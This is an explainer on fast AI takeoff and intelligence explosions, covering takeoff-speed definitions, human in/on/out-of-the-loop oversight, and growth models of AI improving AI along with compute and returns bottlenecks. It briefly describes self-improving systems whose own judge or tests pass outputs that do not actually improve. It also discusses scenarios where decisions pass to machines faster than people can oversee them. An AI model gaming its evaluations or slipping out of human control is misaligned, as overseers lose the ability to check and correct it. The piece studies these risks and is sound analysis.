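# Fast AI takeoff: what happens if machines improve themselves and decide faster than people can follow

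## What is a fast takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to far superhuman AI, and a fast takeoff is one that takes months or less. People who expect a fast takeoff usually argue that AI research is intellectual work like any other, so AI systems that become good at it will speed up the development of their own successors. This feedback is called an intelligence explosion when it compresses years of progress into months or less.

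Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones, though people may still do part of the work. Compute is the computing hardware and processing time that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines it more strictly as AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

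Recursive self-improvement is the most confusing of these terms. AI companies disagree about what counts, according to an Associated Press explainer in Fortune, *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Some use the term whenever AI helps make better models, others only when AI pursues that goal with full autonomy. In the loose sense, it has happened for years, because programmers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had not reached the strict version by September 2026. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a very inclusive definition, which covers cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Under that definition, we can infer little from recursive self-improvement about whether an explosion will follow.

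### Good's argument and what it assumes

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good (1959) described how this could happen in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, arguing that a good enough machine can design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. His better-known version of the argument is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

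In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often omit this condition, including Chalmers's and Ord's. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument does not depend on it.

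Good's argument depends on several premises he left unstated, most of which Chalmers made explicit. One is that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared across humans and machines, which many researchers doubt. Chalmers avoids this premise by replacing intelligence with any ability that can be used to create systems with more of that ability. Programming is a candidate, since a system that programs better than people could write a system that programs better still. The explosion would then be in that ability and any others that increase with it. Scientific skill may well be one of these, but the link to wisdom or happiness is much less obvious.

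Another premise is that people, or the AI itself, can extend the method that first produces human-level AI. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence every day, but doing more of it does not yield geniuses. A perfect software copy of a human brain might stop at the human level for the same reason, although many fast copies could help find another method. Machine learning looks easier to extend, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

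The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, the total gain exceeds a factor of one hundred after 49 generations. Chalmers shows how the thesis might fail with a case in which a gain of 10 percent leads to only 5 percent in the next generation, 2.5 percent in the one after, and so on. The total gain then stays below 22 percent, however many generations follow. Good gave no reason to expect the first pattern over the second, and much of the later literature is an attempt to find one.

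Chalmers adds the condition that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. A war, a decision to prevent the research, or a lack of interest in it could stop them.

Even if all its premises are true, Good's argument doesn't specify how quickly machines would improve. Chalmers separately assumes that machines above the human level would run on hardware much faster than brains, which should shorten the later steps. But his own version of the argument requires only that each step after human-level AI come within decades, so the argument could be sound even if the takeoff were slow.

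### From the explosion to its speed

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought speed into the discussion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and people. Vinge called the event the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the world stop working, and thought it might surprise even the researchers who set it off. He also rejected Good's hope that the machine would be docile, arguing that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human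 intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, gave the idea a timetable, which Chalmers quotes. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AI systems do that work, the next doubling takes two years, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before, because the AI systems themselves run faster. The doubling times add up to four years, by the end of which speed would be infinite. Infinite speed is physically impossible, and Yudkowsky later disowned the estimate. In 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length whether an AI system could improve itself very quickly, a scenario nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, then framed the question as one of returns, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using what it already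 has to improve itself. The growth equations of the 2020s are attempts to quantify those returns.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The duration determines which responses are feasible. A treaty takes years to negotiate, so in a takeoff of days only preparations already in place would help. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoffs, lays out his argument in ten steps and finds it unconvincing. It identifies the weakest step as the assumption that an AI project would soon supply most of the inputs to its own progress, since every project so far has relied on the rest of the world.

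Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. A three-month takeoff is therefore fast by their definition but moderate by Bostrom's. Their broader definition is more useful for questions about human oversight, because few legislatures or courts can deal with something wholly new in three months.

### Why "slow" can still be quick

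In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that doesn't refer to human-level AI. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, while at a more familiar rate of 3 percent it takes 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be an economic upheaval without modern precedent, and slow only in comparison with the faster growth that follows it.

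The research group AI Impacts checked estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC for the pattern behind the definition, in which the economy doubles in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many. Its *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists two cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one in the millennia before, around the beginnings of agriculture. The older estimates are sparse, and two cases in twelve thousand years are a weak basis for a forecast. Still, their rarity suggests that growth usually speeds up in stages.

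Christiano expects stages again because a somewhat worse version of any technology is easier to build and comes first. He argues that very powerful AI will precede incredibly powerful AI and will already have transformed the economy. Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published chat log. He agreed that precursors always exist, but his main objection was that one with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the impact. Chimpanzees, for example, share nearly all of the human brain's design but have not built spacecraft. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, added little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in playing strength. Rules and habits also limit the impact of weaker systems. A vaccine designed in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the same approvals. Yudkowsky therefore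 expected world output to stay on trend until an AI system was strong enough to bypass those barriers, and then to depart from it abruptly.

Christiano's essay had already addressed the comparison with chimpanzees. It argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness at every stage, so AI's usefulness should increase more evenly. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows what is possible, because a modest change in design made humans competent in many fields at once. The disagreement comes down to whether AI developers will find a similar change before weaker systems have spread through the economy, and neither comparison can settle that.

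World output is an awkward measure of takeoff speed because, as the online post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out, AI could improve steadily for years and show up in economic statistics only near the end. A reply, evidently by Christiano himself, considers a simple case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour and its output triples every year. In the year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, the total goes from two units to four, which is the first one-year doubling. Over the previous four years, the total went from just above one unit to two, and ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling too. The four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling starts, so the takeoff counts as slow, but barely. If AI output grew somewhat faster, the takeoff would count as fast. The reply raises the odds of a fast takeoff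 in this sense from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, with nearly all of the increase in cases close to the boundary.

The terms "slow" and "fast" are confusing partly because people have used them to describe both speed and continuity. Speed is how long the takeoff lasts, and continuity is whether capabilities follow a trend that people could have extrapolated or jump away from it. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, treats the two as independent, so all four combinations are possible. Decades of gradual progress with a few surprising breakthroughs would be slow and discontinuous, while a curve that steepened every month without a break would be fast and continuous. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the work of the forecaster Tom Davidson, compares a fast, continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still too steep to ski down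 safely. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent in about three years, and is well past human ability within another year.

Continuous progress lets developers test a safety measure on a weaker system with some confidence that it will also work on the next one. A longer takeoff gives them time to act on the results.

### In, on and out of the loop

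How much control people keep during a takeoff depends on their role in each decision. A person in the loop approves every decision before it takes effect. A person on the loop lets the system act and can step in to stop it. A person out of the loop can only observe.

Suppose a banking app pays a customer's household bills. If the app asks the customer to confirm each payment, the customer is in the loop. If it pays automatically but announces each payment a day ahead, with a button to cancel, the customer is on the loop. If the customer learns of the payments from a statement at the end of the month and cannot reverse them, the customer is out of the loop. Being on the loop requires enough time to step in. If the app announced a payment one second ahead instead of one day, the button would still be there, but the customer would in practice be out of the loop.

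### Three claims in one scenario

A fast takeoff scenario combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others: AI improves AI, progress outruns human understanding, and decisions pass to machines. Good had already combined them. His machines design their successors, he declined to guess what principles the later ones would work on, and in the 1959 version people hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. Detailed scenarios such as AI 2027, which forecasters published in 2025, also combine them.

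AI can improve AI while people keep up. If each round of improvement yields less than the one before, as in Chalmers's example of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent, the process ends with somewhat better tools that researchers still understand.

AI can advance faster than people can understand it even without improving itself. The CeSIA textbook describes a "hardware overhang", in which the world already has enough chips to run many powerful AI systems and lacks only the software. If human programmers then found the software, large numbers of these systems could appear almost at once. Ord thinks self-improvement would make the problem worse because it would probably speed up the creation of new capabilities more than safety research or public deliberation. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that existing institutions may face decisions far faster than they can make them.

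Finally, decisions can pass to machines that are neither superhuman nor improving. Trading programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, and the firms that own them review the results afterwards. Conversely, officials could keep the legal power to approve every step of an intelligence explosion, yet approve steps they did not understand.

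## How would self-improvement work, and how fast could it run?

### Once around the loop

Suppose an AI system does a researcher's job at an AI company. It starts with an idea, for instance that models would learn more from the same data if the hardest examples came last. It writes the code and tests the change on small models, because a full-size trial would cost too much. If the change improves the small models, the company includes it in its next large training run, which adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The company then evaluates the new model. If it is a better researcher than the old one, it takes over the job and the cycle repeats.

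Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe self-improvement as a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. Older technologies have had similar loops. For example, engineers use fast chips to run the software that designs faster chips. AI research may differ in how much of the work its own product does. If AI does a tenth of the work and people do the rest, even an infinitely fast AI system saves only a tenth of the time. If AI does all of it, a system that works twice as fast halves the time.

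People use "self-improvement" for different kinds of change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by what the system improves. In the largest group, a system improves while it is in use, by revising its answers or rewriting its scaffold, the prompts, tools, memory and code around a model that turn it into an agent. In another group, a model trains on data it has generated, so the gain stays in its weights. The remaining systems improve the evaluator that determines what counts as better, or automate AI research itself. Nearly all of these papers study bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard and people check the results. An open-ended loop would also change the standard, leaving nothing outside the loop to show whether the changes were improvements.

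Even with a fixed standard, evaluation can go wrong. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In a robotics experiment, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never managed the task it was meant to learn. Evaluation is more reliable in code and mathematics, because a program either passes its tests or fails them and a computer can check a proof.

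A better model is also not necessarily a better researcher. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies in which researchers described their systems as recursively self-improving. In 26 of these, the researchers claimed to have produced a better improvement procedure, but only 4 of the 26 tested the old and new procedures from the same starting system, with the same budget, to see which produced the better successor. Without that test, the gain could come from extra computing or a better starting point. A loop with a fixed improvement procedure can still produce a better model in every round, and many useful systems work this way. The published evidence for the last step, which makes the loop recursive, is therefore thin, though AI companies may know more than they publish.

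### Seconds, months and years

Several such loops can run at once, at very different speeds. In Ord's examples, an agent could redesign its scaffold in seconds, while developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips, could take decades.

The fastest self-improvement loops probably run out of improvements early. An agent can rewrite its scaffold (its prompts and tools), test the result and rewrite it again within seconds, but the underlying model stays the same. The scaffold is only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so Ord thinks this loop is very unlikely to take off on its own.

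Better training methods change the model itself, and each round of improvement takes weeks to months. The longest part is pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier training runs can take three months or more. Post-training, the later stage that prepares the model for particular kinds of work, is usually shorter, so a company can improve the same model several times without repeating pretraining. It is unclear how much a company can improve a model this way.

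A better chip takes years to design, manufacture and install in data centres. AI can speed up the design much more easily than the other two steps.

This difference in speed is one reason to expect software to come first. A company can put an improved model to work almost immediately on the chips it already owns. The other is that AI systems are rapidly getting better at the work behind software progress. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have detailed data on how their own staff do it and a strong commercial motive to automate it. An explosion is called software-driven if it comes from software alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. The fixed stock might hold it back by limiting experiments, though better chips could add to it later.

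### The growth model

The speed of a software-driven explosion depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds research labour, but the easy ideas go first, so further progress requires more labour. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, for example how much it achieves with a given amount of compute.
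- t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is effective research labour, the amount of research work that people and AI systems do at a given time.
- λ (lambda) is the return to research labour. Doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ.
- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. For a fixed research staff, A grows by the same percentage every month if β is 0, and by the same absolute amount every month if β is 1.

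When people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. With a fixed staff and any β above 0, the percentage growth of A would gradually fall. The economist Charles Jones, who introduced this kind of model in 1995, attributed steady technological growth to a growing population, which supplies more and more researchers.

Full automation changes this because E then depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = k·A, where k is a constant that reflects the stock of chips. Substituting this into the first equation gives the standard model of a software-driven explosion:

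dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

The constant c equals k^λ and sets the initial speed. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the one before.

In this model, progress continues even when r is below 1, unlike in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains. A eventually passes every level, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Ord points out that this unlimited growth is a by-product of the equation's simple form, and that growth can level off in more flexible equations.

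Ord's paper uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. This exponent and the ratio λ/β are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1, but their values usually differ. With λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, for example, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.6.

Simple models like this one can help METR, a group that assesses the risks of frontier AI, judge whether to expect the rapid growth in AI capabilities over the past five years to accelerate (METR, 2026).

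### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of historical estimates for three subfields of AI research. The ratio r is then about 1.39, and λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency.

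| Doubling of A | Length in months | Months since the start | A compared with the start | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 times | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 times | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128 times | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 times | 11.4 times |

After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times the speed, a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes late, and after more than ten months the growth rate has only slightly more than doubled.

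Because the lengths of the doublings form a geometric series, the sum can be extended from nine doublings to infinitely many, which gives 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or about 19 months. The model therefore reaches infinity less than two months after the ninth doubling. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the sum this way and shows that the date depends on how one reads the starting figure. If 4.5 months describes the growth rate at the first instant, growth is already accelerating during the first doubling, which then takes 3.9 months, and the model reaches infinity after 16.65 months.

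The example depends heavily on λ being above 1. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the research workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Jones's model normally keeps λ at 1 or below, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. With λ = 1 and β = 1.01, r would be just under 1 and there would be no acceleration. Both values come from the same historical data, so a lower λ might well go with a lower β, but the result has little room for error. Chan and colleagues warn that compute grew along with the research workforce in those years, which could make r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

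Luck also matters if progress comes from a few large ideas. Li and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with improvements that arrive at random, more often as A rises. If each idea improves A by 1 percent, the luck averages out, and in 90 percent of cases the model reaches infinity after 15.5 to 17.9 months. If each idea doubles A, that range widens to 9.7 to 31.9 months. The uncertainty stays equally large relative to the time left, even close to the explosion. With these larger ideas, a response that takes twelve months to prepare has a 95 percent chance of being ready in time only if preparation starts while doublings still take at least 5.6 months on average. The example begins with doublings at 4.5 months, which is already too late to have that chance. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

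By the time a model like this reaches infinity, it has stopped describing the world. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two coauthors fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth had been speeding up for much of that record, so the curve described the past reasonably well before it failed. A growth model of AI could likewise predict many doublings correctly and still get the last ones wrong.

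### Why generation time matters

The worked example runs into difficulty well before it reaches infinity. Its third doubling takes 2.6 months, which is shorter than a long training run today, and its ninth takes about two weeks. Doublings this short are possible, because one training run could include several doublings' worth of improvements, but the equation also assumes that each improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. Under that assumption, AI researchers in the ninth doubling already benefit from the eighth, but if improvements have to wait for a training run, those researchers are still using an older model.

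Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Because each trip takes time, progress rises in steps, like the howl of a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Steps that short are easy to ignore, but a smooth curve is a much worse approximation when each step takes three months.

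Ord's main result, published in August 2026, gives the two exact conditions under which a curve made of such steps can have a vertical asymptote, reaching infinity at a finite time. The improvements from successive trips must add up to infinity, and the times those trips take must add up to a finite total. The first condition is easy to meet, because even a fixed gain per trip adds up to infinity over infinitely many trips. The second requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. Otherwise, only finitely many trips have finished by any given date, each adding a finite amount, so A is still finite.

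Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one of Ord's examples, each trip multiplies A by 2^A, so A grows extremely fast. But the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which sum to infinity, so A never reaches a vertical asymptote. In another example, each trip adds less than the last, but the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units of time. The slightly larger exponent makes the total time finite, and A reaches infinity within that time.

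The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had described a simple case in 1985, with the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's 1996 timetable. In it, AI researchers who run on the computers they develop double computing speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on. The generation time halves each round, so the series meets Ord's second condition.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed-up need not be exponential for the total time to stay finite. If the nth generation of machines takes 2/n² years, the first four take two years, six months, about 2.7 months and 1.5 months, and infinitely many generations take about 3.3 years in total. If the nth generation takes 2/n years, the total grows without limit, but slowly enough that a hundred generations would take about ten years.

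Real computers would not follow either series for long. Each doubling of chip performance has required more research labour and capital than the last, and a factory needs a minimum time to produce new chips. Training has similar limits. Chan and colleagues note that better algorithms would let a model reach a given ability with less training, so a company could use some of its gains to shorten training runs. Ord expects these savings to reach a limit, so each generation would still take some minimum time.

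Growth can be faster than exponential even if each trip around the loop takes some minimum time. Suppose each trip takes a month and adds A² to A. Starting from 2, A grows to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then more than three million. It soon becomes too large to write down, but it is finite at every date. In the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after half a month.

Li and colleagues add a delay to the worked example, so that improvements add to the research workforce only after a fixed time. They prove that any delay, however short, removes the infinity. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A thousandfold increase would then become a millionfold increase about six months later, and a trillionfold increase six months after that. Growth in the model is therefore finite but still too fast to manage, at least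 for as long as r stays above 1.

Retraining's effect on how long an explosion takes may matter more than the loss of the asymptote. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought published as a rough research note, estimates the delay if every new generation needs a training run from scratch. If the initial run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions are extreme. If the initial run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, and more than seven months. Governments could therefore have most of a year to respond or only a few months, depending on the length of a training run.

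During an intelligence explosion, it would be hard to tell which kind of growth was under way. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. That is faster than exponential, and under the standard model it would lead to a vertical asymptote, where the measure becomes infinite in finite time. Ord shows that if the growth rate instead kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would never reach an asymptote. Whether a curve reaches one depends on its whole future course, so no finite stretch of data can settle the question. Companies can at least measure generation times directly, and Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report them.

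### From explosion to plateau

If the generation time has a minimum, an intelligence explosion would probably go through several phases. In Ord's version, growth is exponential at first, while humans do the research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, the growth rate stops rising. If each trip still improves A by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but faster than when humans did the research. Eventually the improvements get smaller, and A levels off.

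To illustrate the middle phases, suppose the floor is one month and each trip improves A by 50 percent. A would then grow about 130-fold in a year, compared with about sixfold if it doubled every 4.5 months. Nobody knows the real floor or the real improvement per trip, but the example shows that a company could make years' worth of progress in one year without any infinity in the equations.

The height of the plateau is just as uncertain. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another design could achieve on the same chips. Training data may lack information that nobody has written down, and collecting it through experiments takes time. An explosion could also stall early because of a weakness in the AI system that started it. Ord therefore warns against picturing the result as a perfect reasoner.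 Two explosions that began with different systems might end at different levels.

Even a constant speedup would be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speedup never grew, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law would face twenty years of change in the meantime. People outside the AI companies might not be able to tell this from a true explosion for some time.

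### What does A measure?

All of these results are about A, but nobody has settled what A should be, and the choice can determine whether there is an explosion.

The simplest choice for A is how efficiently a system runs. If software improvements halve the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many researchers of the same ability. A is then proportional to the number of AI workers, as the growth model requires. But this models what Ord calls a labour explosion, which ends with an enormous number of researchers, none of them cleverer than the first. Chan and colleagues doubt that an extremely large number of mediocre researchers could always replace one genius, and some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many workers there are. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since an AI workforce could also work on making its successors more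 intelligent.

A can also measure the efficiency of training. If a company can train a given model with half the compute, it can use the same chips to train a more capable one. That gives it better researchers rather than more of them, so someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues again assume that effective labour rises in proportion to A, which they call potentially questionable. The worked example depends on this assumption, because its starting pace of 4.5 months and the existing estimates of r both describe the efficiency of training.

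Small changes to that assumption have large effects. If effective labour rises only with the square root of A, the return to A through labour is half of 1.40, or 0.70. That is below β, so each doubling takes about 24 percent longer than the last and there is no explosion. If labour instead rises with A^1.5, because a somewhat better researcher can solve problems that many ordinary ones cannot, each doubling takes less than half as long as the one before. The model then reaches infinity after about eight and a half months instead of nineteen. No measurement yet shows which assumption is closest to the truth.

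Intelligence itself is the most natural measure but also the hardest to use. Researchers disagree about what it is. The computer scientist François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system learns new abilities, so a system that has learned a lot from enormous amounts of data may not be very intelligent. Benchmarks measure many separate abilities, and researchers have no agreed way to weight them into one number.

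People who agree on which of two systems is more intelligent might still disagree on how much more intelligent it is. For example, chess programs have gained roughly the same number of points each year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. But Elo is logarithmic, so a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. The same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds, and both descriptions are correct. A claim that AI is improving "exponentially" therefore means little unless it specifies the scale.

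A vertical asymptote depends less on the scale. If A goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the threshold is the same for any two measures that can only go to infinity together. But some measures can go to infinity while others stay finite. If a machine stops making mistakes, its mean time between failures becomes infinite, while its success rate reaches 100 percent. The infinity comes from the choice of measure and doesn't mean that anything impossible has happened.

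Ord thinks that METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, partly has this problem. It measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test. It might still be worse than people at learning from experience or from few examples, and another system might still solve harder problems with much less compute.

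Gains in efficiency could also overstate gains in general ability. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Unlimited compute would allow unlimited practice on such problems, but it might help much less with work whose quality is hard to score. Ord concludes that even if an explosion in efficiency ran its full course, it might not produce a system better than people at everything.

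## What could slow it down or stop it?

The growth model leaves out most of what research needs besides researchers. Even if AI systems multiplied the research workforce, shortages of new ideas, chips for experiments, data, human judgement or time could still hold research back. Nobody has seen a field's workforce grow a thousandfold in a few years, so the evidence on these obstacles comes from periods of much slower growth.

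### Diminishing returns

The easy ideas are found first, so software progress under full automation accelerates only if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. Roughly, r is 1 if doubling the research input doubles the software's efficiency, and 2 if doubling the input quadruples the efficiency.

The values of λ and β in the worked example come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. They estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured input by the number of papers each field produced every year, and output by existing estimates of how quickly better software had reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance. They had only an average rate of progress for each field, which many combinations of λ and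 β could explain. They therefore used a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad range of values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals are much wider. For language models, the interval is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, at which progress would gradually fade.

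Paper counts are a poor measure of how many people train models inside companies, so Ho and Whitfill also collected figures for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. Each year, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If compute makes up two thirds of the research input, in line with OpenAI's budget, the total input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency. That puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold, assuming software improved at a constant rate.

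The paper-based estimates may overstate the returns to research, because some of the gains they credit to it may have come from growing compute. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs.

Other errors probably lowered the estimates. Most of the estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools around a model. The OpenAI figures also leave out academic research, which the company draws on and where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including it would show slower growth in research effort for the same progress, which would raise r. Nobody knows whether these errors are larger than the ones that raised the estimates.

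### Compute for experiments

If an AI company's software becomes more efficient, it can run many more AI researchers on the same chips, but those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Whether a shortage of chips stops an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the supply of chips limits research effort even if labour is unlimited.

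In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and r must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, ideas must become easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did become easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

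They estimated σ at 2.58 from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. This suggests that compute and labour are substitutes, because buyers shift their spending towards a cheaper input when it can replace a more expensive one.

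The result reverses if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages because those runs grew so quickly. Companies then spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without something. Under this assumption, σ is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

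Neither estimate is solid. Together the four companies supply only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu took OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research compute to training compute, one to three, from a single press report and applied it to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

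One reply, from Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, is that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. This helps if small experiments are enough, but not if experiments have to keep up with frontier models, because the same algorithms make those models more capable too.

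A better reply is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. If results carry over from experiments a thousandth of the size, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. A fixed advantage would not change whether an explosion is possible, but the limit would loosen if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small scales already works, although small experiments may be of little use for predicting what works at ever larger scales.

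Experiments could settle much of this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. Others could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The most informative tests would need as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations have. AI companies could help more cheaply by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems.

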